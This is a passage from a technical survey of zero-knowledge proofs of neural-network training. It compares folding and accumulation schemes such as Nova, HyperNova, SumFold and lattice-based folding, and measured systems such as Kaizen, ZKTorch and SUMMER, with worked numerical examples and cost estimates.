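Between steps, the prover has to keep the full vectors $W$ and $E$ of the running claim. For a step of a million constraints, the two claims and their witnesses take up about 60 MB. This memory grows with the size of the step but not with the number of steps. Multiplying by random values of $r$ turns every entry into a full-size field element of about 32 bytes, even where the original value was a single bit.

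Sending these vectors to the verifier would let it check the run by testing every constraint, but would also disclose private values and use a lot of data. The prover instead folds the latest claim into the running claim one last time and produces a SNARK for the result. An ordinary SNARK would be impractical because its circuit would have to recompute the commitments to $W$ and $E$, with one point multiplication per entry. Kothapalli and colleagues therefore adapt Spartan, a sumcheck-based SNARK that can treat the existing commitments as polynomial commitments.

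The compressed proof is 8 to 9 kB. Producing it takes about 24 microseconds per constraint, or 25 seconds for the million-constraint step, and the trainer needs to do this only once. Compressing after every step would add about 70 hours to the run. A trainer who wants to publish intermediate proofs can compress every 24 steps, which roughly doubles the total proving time.

A compressed proof is short but not necessarily quick to check. With Pedersen commitments, the verifier's work grows in proportion to the size of the step, and in Kothapalli and colleagues' tests a compressed proof took about twice as long to check as the uncompressed one. Their current library offers two remedies. One is a commitment scheme based on KZG, which can reuse another system's secret setup. The other is a version of Spartan that processes the circuit in advance, so checking time no longer depends on the size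 of the step.

### HyperNova and CycleFold

R1CS allows only one multiplication per constraint. Other formats allow more, which can make a circuit much smaller, but folding them with Nova's method produces more cross terms, and the prover must commit to each one. Kothapalli and Setty illustrate this with MinRoot, a function designed to be slow to compute. One iteration takes one degree-5 constraint instead of three R1CS constraints, but the prover's point multiplications per iteration fall only from six to five.

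In HyperNova, the prover first applies sumcheck to the latest claim, which leaves claims that are linear in the private values. Linear claims can be added without cross terms: if $a\cdot Z_1 = v_1$ and $a\cdot Z_2 = v_2$, then $a\cdot(Z_1 + rZ_2) = v_1 + rv_2$. The prover therefore needs only one long MSM per step, to commit to the witness, whatever the degree of the constraints. The linking circuit needs one point multiplication instead of two, but it also has to check the sumcheck messages, which takes a number of hashes that grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints. *NeutronNova* (2026) needs only a constant amount of hashing but three point multiplications, and its prover still spends most of its time committing to the witness.

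HyperNova also allows several step functions in one run, each with its own running claim. The prover's work at each step depends mainly on the function used at that step. A trainer who measures the error on held-out data every 1,000 steps could give this measurement its own circuit instead of including it in the circuit for every training step.

Nova's library originally alternated between two curves to handle the mismatch between a curve's two fields, with a folding verifier in the circuits on both. An early version had a security flaw, which its developers have since fixed. Kothapalli and Setty report in *CycleFold* that the second curve's circuit has about 10,000 multiplication gates under this two-curve approach. For HyperNova, that circuit would be far larger because it would have to check sumcheck messages from the first curve's field, where each multiplication would take thousands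 of constraints.

CycleFold moves only the point multiplication to the second curve. The main circuit does everything else in its own field and takes the result as a private input. A small circuit on the second curve, with 1,000 to 1,500 gates, checks the result. The main circuit then uses Nova's protocol to fold the claim about this small circuit into a separate running claim. The commitments in that claim are points on the second curve, whose coordinates lie in the main circuit's field, so the main circuit can do this fold without imitating another field's arithmetic. Without a second curve, the main circuit would need a million gates or more to do the point multiplication.

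The gates that CycleFold saves hardly matter in a large training step. Its main benefit comes at the end of the run, if the trainer wants a very short proof on a single pairing-friendly curve. The final SNARK must then also cover the claims on the second curve. Kothapalli and Setty estimate that covering those claims would take over 70 million gates with the older approach, and less than a tenth of that with CycleFold.

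### Hiding the training data

The running witness is a weighted sum of private values from every step, so it may reveal information about the data. Nova originally relied on the final SNARK to hide the witness, which requires a zero-knowledge version of Spartan with a slower verifier. HyperNova instead folds in a random claim before producing the final SNARK, and Nova's library now does the same.

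In relaxed R1CS, the prover can easily generate a random true claim by picking random values for everything except $E$, then computing the $E$ that makes the constraints hold. In the toy constraint, the random values might be $e = 7$, $x = 4$, $g = 1$ and $u = 5$, which require $E = 28 - 5 = 23$. Folding this claim into the one for steps 1 and 2 with $r = 2$ gives a cross term of 61 and the values $e = 4$, $x = 13$, $g = -12$, $u = 14$ and $E = 220$. Both sides of the constraint equal 52. An observer who sees these values learns nothing about the original −10, 5 and −14, because any other values could have produced the same result with an equally likely random claim. The final SNARK therefore has to be short but doesn't have to hide the values it proves.

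This protects the finished proof, but not a training run that passes from one organisation to another partway through. The new organisation needs the witness of the latest claim to fold it, and that witness contains the latest batch and its gradients unmasked. Kothapalli and colleagues left to future work a version of Nova that hides the witness at every step. A single trainer doesn't need that version, because it never hands over the witness.

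### The cost for a neural network

An example network has eight layers, each with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, and is trained on batches of 16 examples. One training step has 23 matrix products of about 4.2 million multiplications each. In R1CS, every multiplication of two private values needs its own constraint and its own entry in $W$, so the products alone need about 96 million constraints and as many entries, although the network has only 2.1 million parameters. Rounding, ReLU and the membership paths for the batch add more constraints.

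Linking adds very little to this, but the prover has to commit to all 96 million products and to a cross term with one entry per constraint. At 1 microsecond per constraint, folding one training step takes over a minute and a half, and folding 10,000 steps takes about 11 days. The vectors $W$ and $E$ of the running claim occupy about 6 GB. Compressing the result adds about 40 minutes, but only has to be done once.

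Most numbers in a training step are small, so committing to them takes less computation. The blog post *Folding Schemes* compares how long Nova's own code and a widely used curve library take to commit to $2^{20}$ values.

| Bits per value | Nova's code (ms) | halo2curves library (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.66 | 226.72 |
| 10 | 15.73 | 249.75 |
| 16 | 34.76 | 370.24 |
| 32 | 52.37 | 417.82 |
| 64 | 98.53 | 282.60 |

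With 16-bit weights and activations, the products have at most 32 bits. Committing to 96 million of them would take about 5 seconds with Nova's code and 38 seconds with the other library. The code would have to store negative numbers as a sign and a small magnitude, because the field represents −2 as the modulus minus 2, which is a full-size number.

Nova benefits from this for only one of its two commitments. The cross term includes values from the running claim, so its entries are full-size however small the latest step's numbers are. HyperNova doesn't commit to a cross term, so its advantage for neural networks is much larger than the reduction from two MSMs to one suggests. Hashes such as Poseidon also produce full-size values, and *Folding Schemes* names Merkle trees as a common reason that folding systems perform poorly. In the example, a batch of 16 images adds under 700,000 such values,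 few compared with the 96 million products. In a model with a few thousand parameters, these values could account for most of the computation.

Even at 5 seconds per step, committing alone would take more than 13 hours over 10,000 steps. The prover spends this time committing to products that a GKR-style proof never commits to. Folding whole steps as circuits therefore suits small models, or steps with little matrix multiplication. For deep networks, it is better to prove the matrix products with sumcheck first and fold only the remaining claims.

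### Lattice-based folding

Because Nova and HyperNova rely on elliptic curves, a quantum computer could break their commitments, and their field must have about 255 bits even though the data values usually fit in 32. *LatticeFold*, the first folding scheme based on lattices, addresses both problems. It works with fields of 32 or 64 bits, and its circuits do not have to emulate another field's arithmetic.

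Lattice schemes use *Ajtai commitments*, which multiply the private vector by a public random matrix, modulo some number $q$. These commitments are homomorphic and shorter than the vector, but they are binding only if the vector's entries are small. For example, suppose the matrix is the single row $(1, 10)$ and $q = 101$. The vectors $(3,2)$ and $(13,1)$ both have the commitment 23, so a prover could open it to either vector. If every entry must be between 0 and 9, only $(3,2)$ is allowed. With a large random matrix, finding two short vectors with the same commitment appears to be infeasible even for a quantum computer.

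Folding makes the entries grow. Adding $3 \cdot (4,1)$ to $(3,2)$ gives $(15,5)$, which is already outside the permitted range. Lattice schemes therefore have to limit this growth, typically by splitting large entries into small digits and proving that all the entries are in range. Much recent research tries to make this more efficient.

Nguyen and Setty (2025) adapted HyperNova to lattices in a scheme called Neo. It works over small fields, such as the integers modulo the 64-bit Goldilocks prime, and committing to a vector of bits takes 32 times less computation than committing to a vector of 32-bit values. This would help most with the bits that rounding and ReLU require. Neo only works with constraint systems that apply the same constraints to many sets of data in parallel. The examples in a batch fit this pattern until the update adds up their gradients. In *Neo and SuperNeo*, Nguyen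 and Setty (2026) remove this restriction while keeping the small field and the faster commitments to small values.

*Cyclo* (Garreta, Lipmaa and colleagues, 2026) checks only the range of each new witness, not the range of the running witness. The running witness's entries then grow by a limited amount at each fold, so the scheme supports a large but bounded number of folds. A trainer would have to choose parameters that cover the planned number of steps. Cyclo's proofs are about 30 kB, a tenth the size of those from an improved version of LatticeFold. *PikkuFold* (Osadnik, 2026) reduces the data sent in each fold to 5.5 kB, excluding commitments to the new inputs, compared with at least 30 kB for Cyclo.

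The linking circuits are still a weakness. *ProtogaLattice* (Balbás, Nitulescu and Plançon, 2026) reports that lattice schemes that rely on sumcheck need very large verifier circuits, partly because of the many hashes, and proposes a scheme with a constant number of rounds. For a training step of 100 million constraints, however, even a linking circuit of a million constraints would add only 1%, so faster commitments to small values matter more. They reduce the work for each committed product, but the prover still has to commit to all 96 million products.

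Lattice schemes also lag behind Nova on privacy. Dall'Ava (2026) notes in *LatticeBlindFold* that in nearly every folding scheme since Nova, including SuperNeo and Cyclo, the messages exchanged during folding leak information about the witnesses. Folding in a random claim at the end hides the final witness, but the messages of that last fold can still leak information. Dall'Ava modifies SuperNeo to prevent this leakage and describes the result as a first lattice-based counterpart to Nova's method.

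## Folding sumcheck claims and polynomial openings

A sumcheck-based proof of a training step contains two kinds of claim that a trainer could combine across steps, each by a different method. The first kind, made before a sumcheck runs, is about a sum, for instance that a matrix product is correct. The second kind, left after the sumcheck finishes, is about the values of committed polynomials at random points. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds to prove how well a finished language model performs. For each layer, sumcheck turns a claim about the layer's output into one claim about its input, which passes to the next sumcheck, and one about its weights, which needs an opening proof.

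### Combining sums

The earlier sumcheck example had weights (1, 3, 2, 5) and inputs (2, 3, 1, 2), with a dot product of 23. Suppose the next training step has weights (1, 2, 2, 4) and inputs (1, 0, 3, 2), with a dot product of 15. Both claims have the same form, a product of two multilinear polynomials summed over the four two-bit strings.

One way to combine the two claims is stacking, which Sun and colleagues use for matrix products. The prover runs a single sumcheck on the first product plus a random $\rho$ times the second, which should sum to $23 + 15\rho$. But the prover needs all the tables at once, so over 10,000 steps the trainer would have to store every table until the end of the run. The sumcheck also ends with a separate evaluation claim for each table.

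To avoid this, the prover has to merge the tables themselves, but simply adding them doesn't work. With $\rho = 3$, adding three times the second step's tables to the first step's gives weights (4, 9, 8, 17) and inputs (5, 3, 10, 8). Their dot product is 263, whereas 23 + 3 × 15 is 68. The difference comes partly from products of one step's weights with the other step's inputs. Nova's cross term solves the same problem.

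### SumFold

*NeutronNova*, first posted in 2024, merges the tables with a method called SumFold, which needs only one round of sumcheck for two claims. It treats the two steps as the points $X = 0$ and $X = 1$ on a line. The weights become $(1,\ 3-X,\ 2,\ 5-X)$ and the inputs become $(2-X,\ 3-3X,\ 1+2X,\ 2)$, so each table changes from the first step's values to the second's as $X$ goes from 0 to 1. Their dot product is

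$$P(X) = 23 - 11X + 3X^2$$

which is 23 at $X = 0$ and 15 at $X = 1$. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The verifier picks a random $\beta$, say 2, and combines the two claimed sums into $(1-\beta)\cdot 23 + \beta\cdot 15 = 7$.
2. The prover sends $q(X) = \big((1-\beta)(1-X) + \beta X\big)\,P(X)$, which here is $(3X-1)(23 - 11X + 3X^2)$.
3. The verifier checks that $q(0) + q(1) = -23 + 30 = 7$.
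4. The verifier picks a random $r$, say 3, and computes $q(3) = 136$. Dividing by the first factor, which is 8 at $X = 3$, gives the new claimed sum, 17.
5. The prover sets $X = 3$ in both tables. The folded weights are (1, 0, 2, 2) and the folded inputs are (−1, −6, 7, 2), and their dot product is indeed 17.

The verifier doesn't need to see any of the tables. If $C$ and $C'$ are commitments to the two steps' weights, the verifier computes the commitment to the folded weights as $(1-r)\,C + r\,C'$, which is $-2C + 3C'$ for $r = 3$, and does the same for the inputs. The result is another claim about a dot product of two four-entry tables, so the prover can fold the third step into it.

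In Nova, the prover has to commit to a cross term with one entry per constraint. In SumFold, the cross terms are already added up, so the prover sends only the four coefficients of $q$.

A prover who claims 25 and 16 instead of 23 and 15 gets the correct total of 7 when $\beta = 2$, but for no other $\beta$. If the total is wrong, the prover must send a false $q$, which can agree with the true one at at most three values of $r$. The chance that false claims lead to a true folded claim is therefore about $4/|\mathbb{F}|$.

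To fold $n$ claims, the prover labels each with a string of $\log_2 n$ bits and runs one round per bit, so folding 1,024 claims takes ten rounds. For four claims and random values 2 and 3, the four tables get the weights 2, −3, −4 and 6. The verifier's work grows with $\log n$, but the prover must read every table, so its work grows in proportion to $n$.

*NeutronNova* also applies SumFold to claims that an expression is zero at every bit string. These include ordinary circuit constraints, lookups and the check that a committed bit is 0 or 1. In its tests, folding a circuit of $2^{20}$ constraints for the hash function SHA-256 took 91 milliseconds, about a tenth of Nova's time.

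### GKRFold

A GKR proof contains sumchecks for every layer of a circuit, so SumFold might compress a set of GKR proofs. *GKRFold*, Tsutsumi's 2025 post on an Ethereum research forum, proposed this. The equation for a GKR layer has three terms: the left and right inputs of the addition gates, and the products from the multiplication gates. Each term is a sum over two labels, and Tsutsumi uses one sumcheck for the inner sum and another for the outer sum. That makes six sumchecks per layer, or $6nd$ for $n$ proofs of $d$ layers.

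All six can be written as a product of two functions. Where there is only one function, Tsutsumi multiplies it by the constant 1. SumFold can then merge all $6nd$ claims. For 10,000 training steps with 20 layers each, it would merge 1.2 million claims in 21 rounds. According to the post, the verifier would be left with one sumcheck and two polynomial evaluations at random points.

Tsutsumi describes the proposal as an early idea. The post contains no implementation or measurements, and leaves the security proof to a later paper. One reader asked how the protocol keeps the random challenges for different layers separate, and how it handles layers of different sizes. Padding every layer to the size of the largest would solve the size problem, but would give the prover more work.

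A more basic difficulty is that GKR produces its claims one after another. The sumcheck for one layer has to finish before the random point for the next layer's claim is known, whereas SumFold merges sumchecks before they finish. The prover could commit to every layer's values in advance, which would let the verifier choose all the points independently. But GKR is attractive mainly because it avoids those commitments, and the post does not discuss this trade-off.

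According to its abstract, *Proofs for Deep Thought*, by Bünz and Chen, presents an accumulation scheme for a modified version of GKR in which the prover commits only to the computation's input and output.

### Combining openings at one point

In the first step of the example, sumcheck left the claims $\tilde w(2,3) = 15$ and $\tilde a(2,3) = 3$. Both are at the same point, so a random combination is enough to merge them. With $\gamma = 4$, the combined table $w + 4a$ is (9, 15, 6, 13), and its extension at (2,3) is 27, which equals 15 + 4 × 3. One opening proof for the combined table replaces two. False claims of 11 and 4 would pass only if $\gamma = 4$, and the verifier picks $\gamma$ after the prover has stated the values.

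With homomorphic commitments, the verifier can compute the commitment to $w + 4a$ from the commitments it already has to $w$ and $a$. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) does this for KZG, using successive powers of $\gamma$ to combine any number of polynomials. The verifier then needs two pairings for the whole group instead of two for each polynomial.

### Combining openings at different points

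In training, consecutive steps leave claims about the same parameters at different points. Step $i$ leaves a claim about its new parameters in $C_{i+1}$. Step $i+1$ starts from those parameters and leaves another claim about them at its own random point. Adding the two claims doesn't give a claim about any polynomial at a single point.

*Mira*, by Beal and Fisch, describes a method for KZG commitments that opens one polynomial at several points with one proof. Suppose the prover claims that $x^2$ equals 1 at $x = 1$ and 9 at $x = 3$. The line through these two points is $4x - 3$. Subtracting it from $x^2$ leaves $x^2 - 4x + 3$, which equals $(x-1)(x-3)$. The claims are true because the difference is divisible by this product, and the prover proves the division in the usual way.

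A more general method is to run another sumcheck, because the value of a multilinear extension is itself a sum. For the weights (1, 3, 2, 5), $\tilde w(2,3)$ is the dot product of the weights with (2, −3, −4, 6), and $\tilde w(1,2) = 8$ is their dot product with (0, 0, −1, 2). With $\gamma = 4$, the two claims combine into

$$(1,3,2,5)\cdot(2,-3,-8,14) = 15 + 4\times 8 = 47$$

The second vector is public. Sumcheck reduces this claim to one about $\tilde w$ at a single new point. The method also reduces claims about two different polynomials to claims at the same new point, which can then be combined as before.

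Kothapalli and Setty use sumcheck in HyperNova to move claims to a common point. The running claim from earlier steps is about an old point, so the prover includes it, with a random multiplier, in the sumcheck for the latest step. Both claims then refer to the same point and can be added. For 10 million parameters, moving claims to a common point takes 24 rounds. With one Poseidon hash per round, the hashing would take about 9,400 circuit constraints.

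Over 10,000 steps, the trainer can therefore merge 20,000 claims about parameters into one. The running polynomial never becomes larger than a single step's polynomial, and the prover opens it once, at the end.

### Hash-based commitments

None of this works directly with a Merkle root, which is not homomorphic. The prover has to encode and hash the combined table and prove that the new root is consistent with the old ones.

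*Accumulation Without Homomorphism* describes a way to do this with Merkle trees and any linear error-correcting code. In a linear code, the encoding of $w + 4a$ is the encoding of $w$ plus four times the encoding of $a$. The verifier can therefore compare the three encodings at random positions. If it checks 100 positions and each of the three trees has 20 levels, it must compute 6,000 hashes. At 300 constraints per hash, the circuit needs 1.8 million constraints, nearly 90 times as many as Nova's entire linking circuit.

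Random checks can also miss a new table that is wrong in only a few positions. These errors can build up from one fold to the next, so the scheme is secure only up to a fixed depth. *NeutronNova* notes that concrete attacks exist beyond that depth. For a run of 10,000 steps, merging the steps in pairs would keep the depth to 14 instead of 10,000.

### Three operations called folding

Papers on proofs of training use the word "folding" for three operations with different guarantees.

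| Operation | Work at each step | What remains at the end | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging claims | The prover commits to the step's tables and merges them with the running tables | One claim, still to be proved | Nova, SumFold |
| Checking sumcheck in a circuit | The prover completes the sumcheck, and a circuit checks its messages while the openings are merged | One proof and one combined opening | Kaizen |
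| Collecting proofs in a Merkle tree | The prover hashes the step's proof into a tree | A root that fixes the list of proofs | SUMMER |

*NeutronNova* formally defines a folding scheme as one that reduces several claims of one form to a single claim of that form, and only merging claims fits this definition. The o1Labs documentation for the Mina blockchain's proof system similarly describes accumulation as a series of protocols that each replace one statement with another.

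Checking a sumcheck in a circuit requires the prover to run a complete sumcheck at every step. *NeutronNova* criticises a proposal to combine Jolt with Nova because it requires an optimised circuit that checks Jolt's proofs, and the prover still has to produce those proofs. For matrix products, however, such a circuit can be small. The 23 products in the eight-layer example network take 167 rounds in total, so hashing their messages with Poseidon takes about 65,000 constraints. Checking opening proofs would take far more, so it helps to postpone and merge them. HyperNova combines checking a sumcheck in a circuit with merging claims.

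A Merkle root shows that the prover has fixed a list of proofs, but not that any of them is valid, since invalid proofs can be hashed too. The proofs therefore need a separate check. Li and Fan write that SUMMER folds its commitments and proofs with Merkle trees, but they also describe recursive composition of the sumcheck and lookup proofs. Chen and colleagues use "Merkle tree reduction" differently, to mean merging accumulators in pairs, and don't mention hashing them.

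### Which gradient-descent claims can merge

SumFold requires the claims to have the same shape. In the example network, every layer has 512 inputs and 512 outputs, and each batch has 16 examples. Over 10,000 steps, the network's matrix products fall into three groups.

| Product | Number of claims | Sum runs over | Rounds in a full sumcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, $A_{\ell-1}W_\ell$ | 80,000 | 512 inputs | 9 |
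| Gradient for the previous layer, $G^Z_\ell W_\ell^\top$ | 70,000 | 512 outputs | 9 |
| Gradient for the weights, $A_{\ell-1}^\top G^Z_\ell$ | 80,000 | 16 examples | 4 |

The forward products and the gradients for the previous layer have tables of the same size, but one uses the weights and the other uses their transpose. A commitment to a matrix isn't a commitment to its transpose, so the simplest design keeps a separate running claim for each group. Layers of different sizes would need more running claims, or padding. A smaller final batch also changes the shape, unless the trainer pads it with empty examples that contribute nothing to the gradient.

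The parameter update has the same form at every step only if the learning rate $\eta$ is constant. With a schedule, $\eta$ changes between steps, so the folding scheme has to treat it as a variable. Multiplying $\eta$ by the gradient then produces cross terms during folding.

Folding matrix-product claims is also difficult because each claim's shape depends on a row point and a column point that the verifier picks at random. Two steps can share these points only if the prover commits to the matrices of both steps before the verifier picks the points. This works for a trainer who folds a large group of steps together. In a running claim, the points are already fixed when the next step begins, so the prover must either include the row and column weights as extra tables in the product, which raises its degree, or finish the sumcheck and merge the evaluation claims, as in HyperNova.

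SumFold also needs commitments to all the matrices it merges, including the activations and gradients that a GKR-style proof leaves uncommitted. In the example, these matrices have about 4.5 million entries per step, excluding the values for rounding and ReLU. That is far fewer than the 96 million products in Nova's R1CS version, but about twice the number of parameters.

Folding does not prove the order of the steps, even when all the shapes match, because correct updates from unrelated runs also produce a true folded claim. The linking circuit must therefore compare each step's output commitment with the next step's input commitment before folding combines them with others.

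Akgül and colleagues make this link by including hashes of the state before and after each step in that step's proof. Their design, which they describe as folding via recursion, combines step proofs into a certificate for each pass over the data, then combines the certificates. A certificate for steps 1 to 100 can join one for steps 101 to 200 if the first ends with the same hash that the second begins with. The proofs can therefore be produced in parallel, but the trainer still has to compute the steps in order because each gradient depends on the parameters from the previous step.

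### Mira and ZKTorch

Mira and ZKTorch show how accumulation performs on neural-network operations, but only for inference. Mira, by Beal and Fisch, is a folding scheme for proofs that rely on pairings. Earlier folding schemes had to write each pairing as a large circuit, whereas Mira folds the pairing equations directly. As in Nova, an error term accounts for the mismatch that folding introduces. Mira mostly folds commitments, which are short, so the accumulator doesn't have to include the full tables they commit to.

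For matrix multiplication, Mira uses cqlin, which processes the matrix in advance so that the prover's work for an $n \times n$ matrix and a vector is proportional to $n$, not $n^2$. One of cqlin's checks contains the $n$th power of a random number, which would create very many cross terms. To avoid this, Beal and Fisch have the prover supply the intermediate squares, so for $n = 512$, nine squarings replace the 512th power.

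In tests on a ten-layer network for recognising handwritten digits, Mira proved inference 1.8 times as fast as Protostar, an earlier folding scheme, and used 1.9 times less memory when the matrices were 256 × 256. EZKL, a library for proving machine-learning computations, ran out of memory on a 240 GB machine when the matrices reached 2,048 × 2,048.

ZKTorch extends Mira to a much wider range of networks. It translates a model into 20 types of basic operation, 13 of which support accumulation. The other seven, which include division, maximum and the check that a value is 0 or 1, appear in only 18 of the 61 kinds of layer it supports. Mira merges each new proof into one running accumulator, while ZKTorch can also merge two accumulators, which lets many merges run in parallel. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on a server with 64 threads and 4 TB of memory.

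| Model | Input | Proving, sequential merging (s) | Proving, parallel merging (s) | Checking, parallel merging (s) | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 token | 1,118 | 880 | 27 | 4.88 MB |
| GPT-J | 2 tokens | 8,663 | 1,398 | 63 | 6.54 MB |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1 token | 5,976 | 2,646 | 100 | 22.85 MB |
| ResNet-50 | 1 image | 12,313 | 6,271 | 63 | 85 kB |

BERT, GPT-J and LLaMA-2-7B are language models, which process text as tokens (words or parts of words). ResNet-50 recognises images. Mystique, an earlier system, produces a 1.27 GB proof for ResNet-50, about 15,000 times as large as ZKTorch's. Much of the saving depends on ZKTorch's compiler, which replaces common patterns of layers with operations that are faster to prove or easier to accumulate. Without it, the ResNet-50 proof would be 200 MB.

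Checking the proof takes over a minute for ResNet-50 and four hours for 3D-UNet, a medical-imaging network, even though the 3D-UNet proof is only 1.4 MB.

Training would remove one of the main advantages of both systems. The preprocessing in cqlin is useful when a matrix stays the same over many inferences, but training changes every weight matrix at every step. ZKTorch also has a general matrix multiplication that needs no fixed matrix and whose proofs it can accumulate. A training version is therefore possible, but it would lose the fast method for convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. AdamW would add a division for every parameter at every step, and ZKTorch doesn't accumulate proofs of division.

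Liang and colleagues point out that a training step also needs a backward pass and an optimizer update. If proving a step therefore takes three times as long as proving inference, each LLaMA-2-7B step would take about 2.2 hours to prove on Chen and colleagues' server, or two and a half years for 10,000 steps, with only one token per batch. Accumulation could merge the resulting proofs into one, but the prover would still have to do this work for every step.

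## Kaizen and SUMMER: complete systems and their measurements

Kaizen and SUMMER each prove complete training steps, including the backward pass and the parameter update, and link them into one proof of the whole run. Kaizen's main test used an image-recognition network, while SUMMER's used a network that processes text one character at a time.

### One iteration of Kaizen

A trainer using Kaizen commits to the dataset and then trains by mini-batch gradient descent. In the design that *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* presents, every iteration ends with a commitment to the current model and a proof of all the training so far. An iteration has five stages:

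1. The trainer computes the new parameters from the old ones and the next batch.
2. The trainer commits to the new parameters and to the extra values for rounding and activation functions.
3. The trainer produces a GKR-style proof of the update, which leaves claims about committed polynomials.
4. The trainer merges the openings that those claims require.
5. The trainer produces a recursive proof, which shows that the current update is correct and that the previous iteration's proof is valid.

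After the first iteration of the one-weight toy run, the trainer would have a commitment to 2 and a proof of one step. After the second, they would have a commitment to 2.25 and a proof of both steps. They could also publish the first proof as evidence of an earlier checkpoint.

Most of the saving comes from keeping the training arithmetic out of the recursive circuit, which only checks the GKR-style proof of the update. For the matrix products in the eight-layer example network, this replaces about 96 million constraints with about 65,000 for hashing the sumcheck messages.

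The circuit also has to handle the opening proofs. Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* that Kaizen reduces this work with an aggregation scheme for multivariate polynomial commitments. Kaizen's Orion commitments are not homomorphic, so the scheme can't add them together the way Nova does with its own commitments.

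### Proving a convolution

Kaizen's test network is convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and computes a dot product at each position. The layer uses each weight in many multiplications per image, so a circuit with a separate gate for each operation would be very large.

Xing and colleagues describe how zkCNN, an earlier system for proving inference, avoids this. It treats a convolution as the multiplication of two polynomials. Suppose the filter has the weights (1, 2) and a tiny one-dimensional image has the values (3, 4). Then

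$$(1+2x)(3+4x) = 3 + 10x + 8x^2$$

and the coefficients 3, 10 and 8 are the result of the convolution. The prover can find them another way. At $x = 0$, 1 and −1, the filter's polynomial equals 1, 3 and −1, and the image's equals 3, 7 and −1. Multiplying the values in pairs gives 3, 21 and 1, and only one polynomial of degree 2 has those three values.

Here the second method takes three products of private values instead of four. For a filter and an image with 1,000 values each, it takes 1,999 instead of a million. The remaining steps, evaluating polynomials and recovering coefficients, only require multiplying private values by public constants. The *fast Fourier transform* does both quickly at specially chosen points, and zkCNN has a sumcheck protocol for it. For an $n \times n$ image, the extra proving work is of order $n^2$, which is less than the work of computing the convolution directly.

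According to Xing and colleagues, Kaizen's step proof handles both linear and nonlinear operations with existing methods and adds several optimizations specific to sumcheck. Kaizen's larger advance is in how it links the proofs of successive training steps.

### Kaizen's test on VGG-11

The test network was a version of VGG-11 with 10 million parameters, and the batch size was 16. Proving took 22 minutes per iteration. The proof was 1.36 MB and took 103 milliseconds to verify. Proof size and verification time don't depend on the number of iterations, so they don't depend on the size of the dataset either, since a larger dataset only means more iterations per pass.

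Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per iteration on VGG-11. The 22-minute figure comes from the February 2024 preprint, so the lower figure may come from a later version.

Both are times for a single iteration. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), which proposes a rival method without cryptographic proofs, notes that Kaizen's published results cover one batch step rather than a whole training run, and that the network is a simplified VGG-11 with fewer parameters than the original. The constant proof size therefore follows from Kaizen's design rather than from a test that proved thousands of steps.

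Kaizen was 43 times as fast as "generic recursive proofs" and needed at least 224 times less memory. Xing and colleagues identify the comparison systems as Fractal, Halo and Nova. The factor of 43 implies that the slower system would need 946 minutes (nearly 16 hours) per iteration.

Generic systems struggle with training because each step involves so many multiplications. The usual version of VGG-11 for 32 × 32-pixel images has about 9.2 million convolutional weights and performs about 153 million multiplications per image in the forward pass and about twice as many in the backward pass. If Kaizen's simplified version is similar, one training step with 16 images takes roughly 7.3 billion multiplications. With one constraint per multiplication, Nova's running vectors $W$ and $E$ would together occupy about 470 GB.

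Kothapalli and colleagues measured 1 microsecond per constraint for Nova on a 16-core server. At that rate, folding this step would take about two hours, which is five or six times as long as Kaizen's 22 minutes rather than 43 times. This estimate ignores some constraints and assumes that a very large circuit runs as efficiently as a small one. Even so, the factor of 43 seems to depend heavily on which system served as the baseline and how many processor cores it used.

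### How batch size affects the time

Hirner and colleagues' proving times for Kaizen on AlexNet, with batches of 4, 8 and 16, lie almost exactly on a straight line:

$$\text{proving time} \approx 192 + 17.6\,B \ \text{seconds}$$

where $B$ is the batch size. The LeNet times fit a similar line, with about 85 seconds plus 6.8 seconds per image.

The fixed part presumably includes work that doesn't depend on the batch, such as committing to the parameters and linking the steps. A larger batch spreads this work over more images. If the time keeps growing linearly, one AlexNet step with 32 images would take about 755 seconds, compared with 949 seconds for two steps of 16. That saves 20%, but the trainer makes half as many updates with the same data, which can change how well the model learns. Each image would still add at least 17.6 seconds, however large the batch.

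### Backpropagation through time

SUMMER proves the training of *recurrent neural networks* (RNNs). An RNN reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a *hidden state*, a vector that carries information from earlier elements to later ones. In a simple RNN, the hidden state at position $t$ is

$$h_t = \tanh(x_t W_x + h_{t-1} W_h + b)$$

where $x_t$ is the current element, $W_x$, $W_h$ and $b$ are parameters, and tanh is an activation function whose output lies between −1 and 1. The network uses the same parameters at every position.

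The trainer finds the gradient by *backpropagation through time* (BPTT). They run the network over the whole sequence, then work backwards from the last position to the first, adding up what each use of a weight contributes to the gradient.

A network with one weight and no tanh illustrates the procedure. Let $h_t = w h_{t-1} + x_t$, with $w = 0.5$, $h_0 = 0$ and an input of 1 at each of three positions. The target for $h_3$ is 2.75, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(h_3 - 2.75)^2$.

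| Position | Hidden state $h_t$ | Gradient with respect to $h_t$ | Contribution to the gradient of $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | −1 | −1.5 |

The last hidden state is 1 too low, so the gradient with respect to it is −1. Moving back one position multiplies this gradient by $w$. Each position contributes its gradient times the previous hidden state to the gradient for $w$. These contributions sum to −2, so a learning rate of 1/8 raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.75.

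Besides correct multiplication, a proof of this step must enforce that the hidden state from each position is the input to the next, that all positions use the same weight, and that the total includes every contribution. If the prover left out position 2's contribution, the gradient would be −1.5 and the weight would rise to only 0.6875.

### Linking positions and linking iterations

Incrementally verifiable computation can also link the positions within one sequence. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) does this for inference with a gated recurrent unit, an RNN that controls how much of its hidden state changes at each position. If one circuit covers all the positions, the circuit, the proving key and the proving time grow with the length of the sequence, and beyond 32 positions the proof needs more memory than is practical. *ZK-HybridFL* therefore uses a circuit for one position and folds the positions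 with Nova.

*zkRNN* (Zarinjouei, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with GKR and recursive proofs. For sequences of up to 256 positions, their proof stays at about 18 kB and takes under 10 seconds to verify. Proving time still grows in proportion to sequence length.

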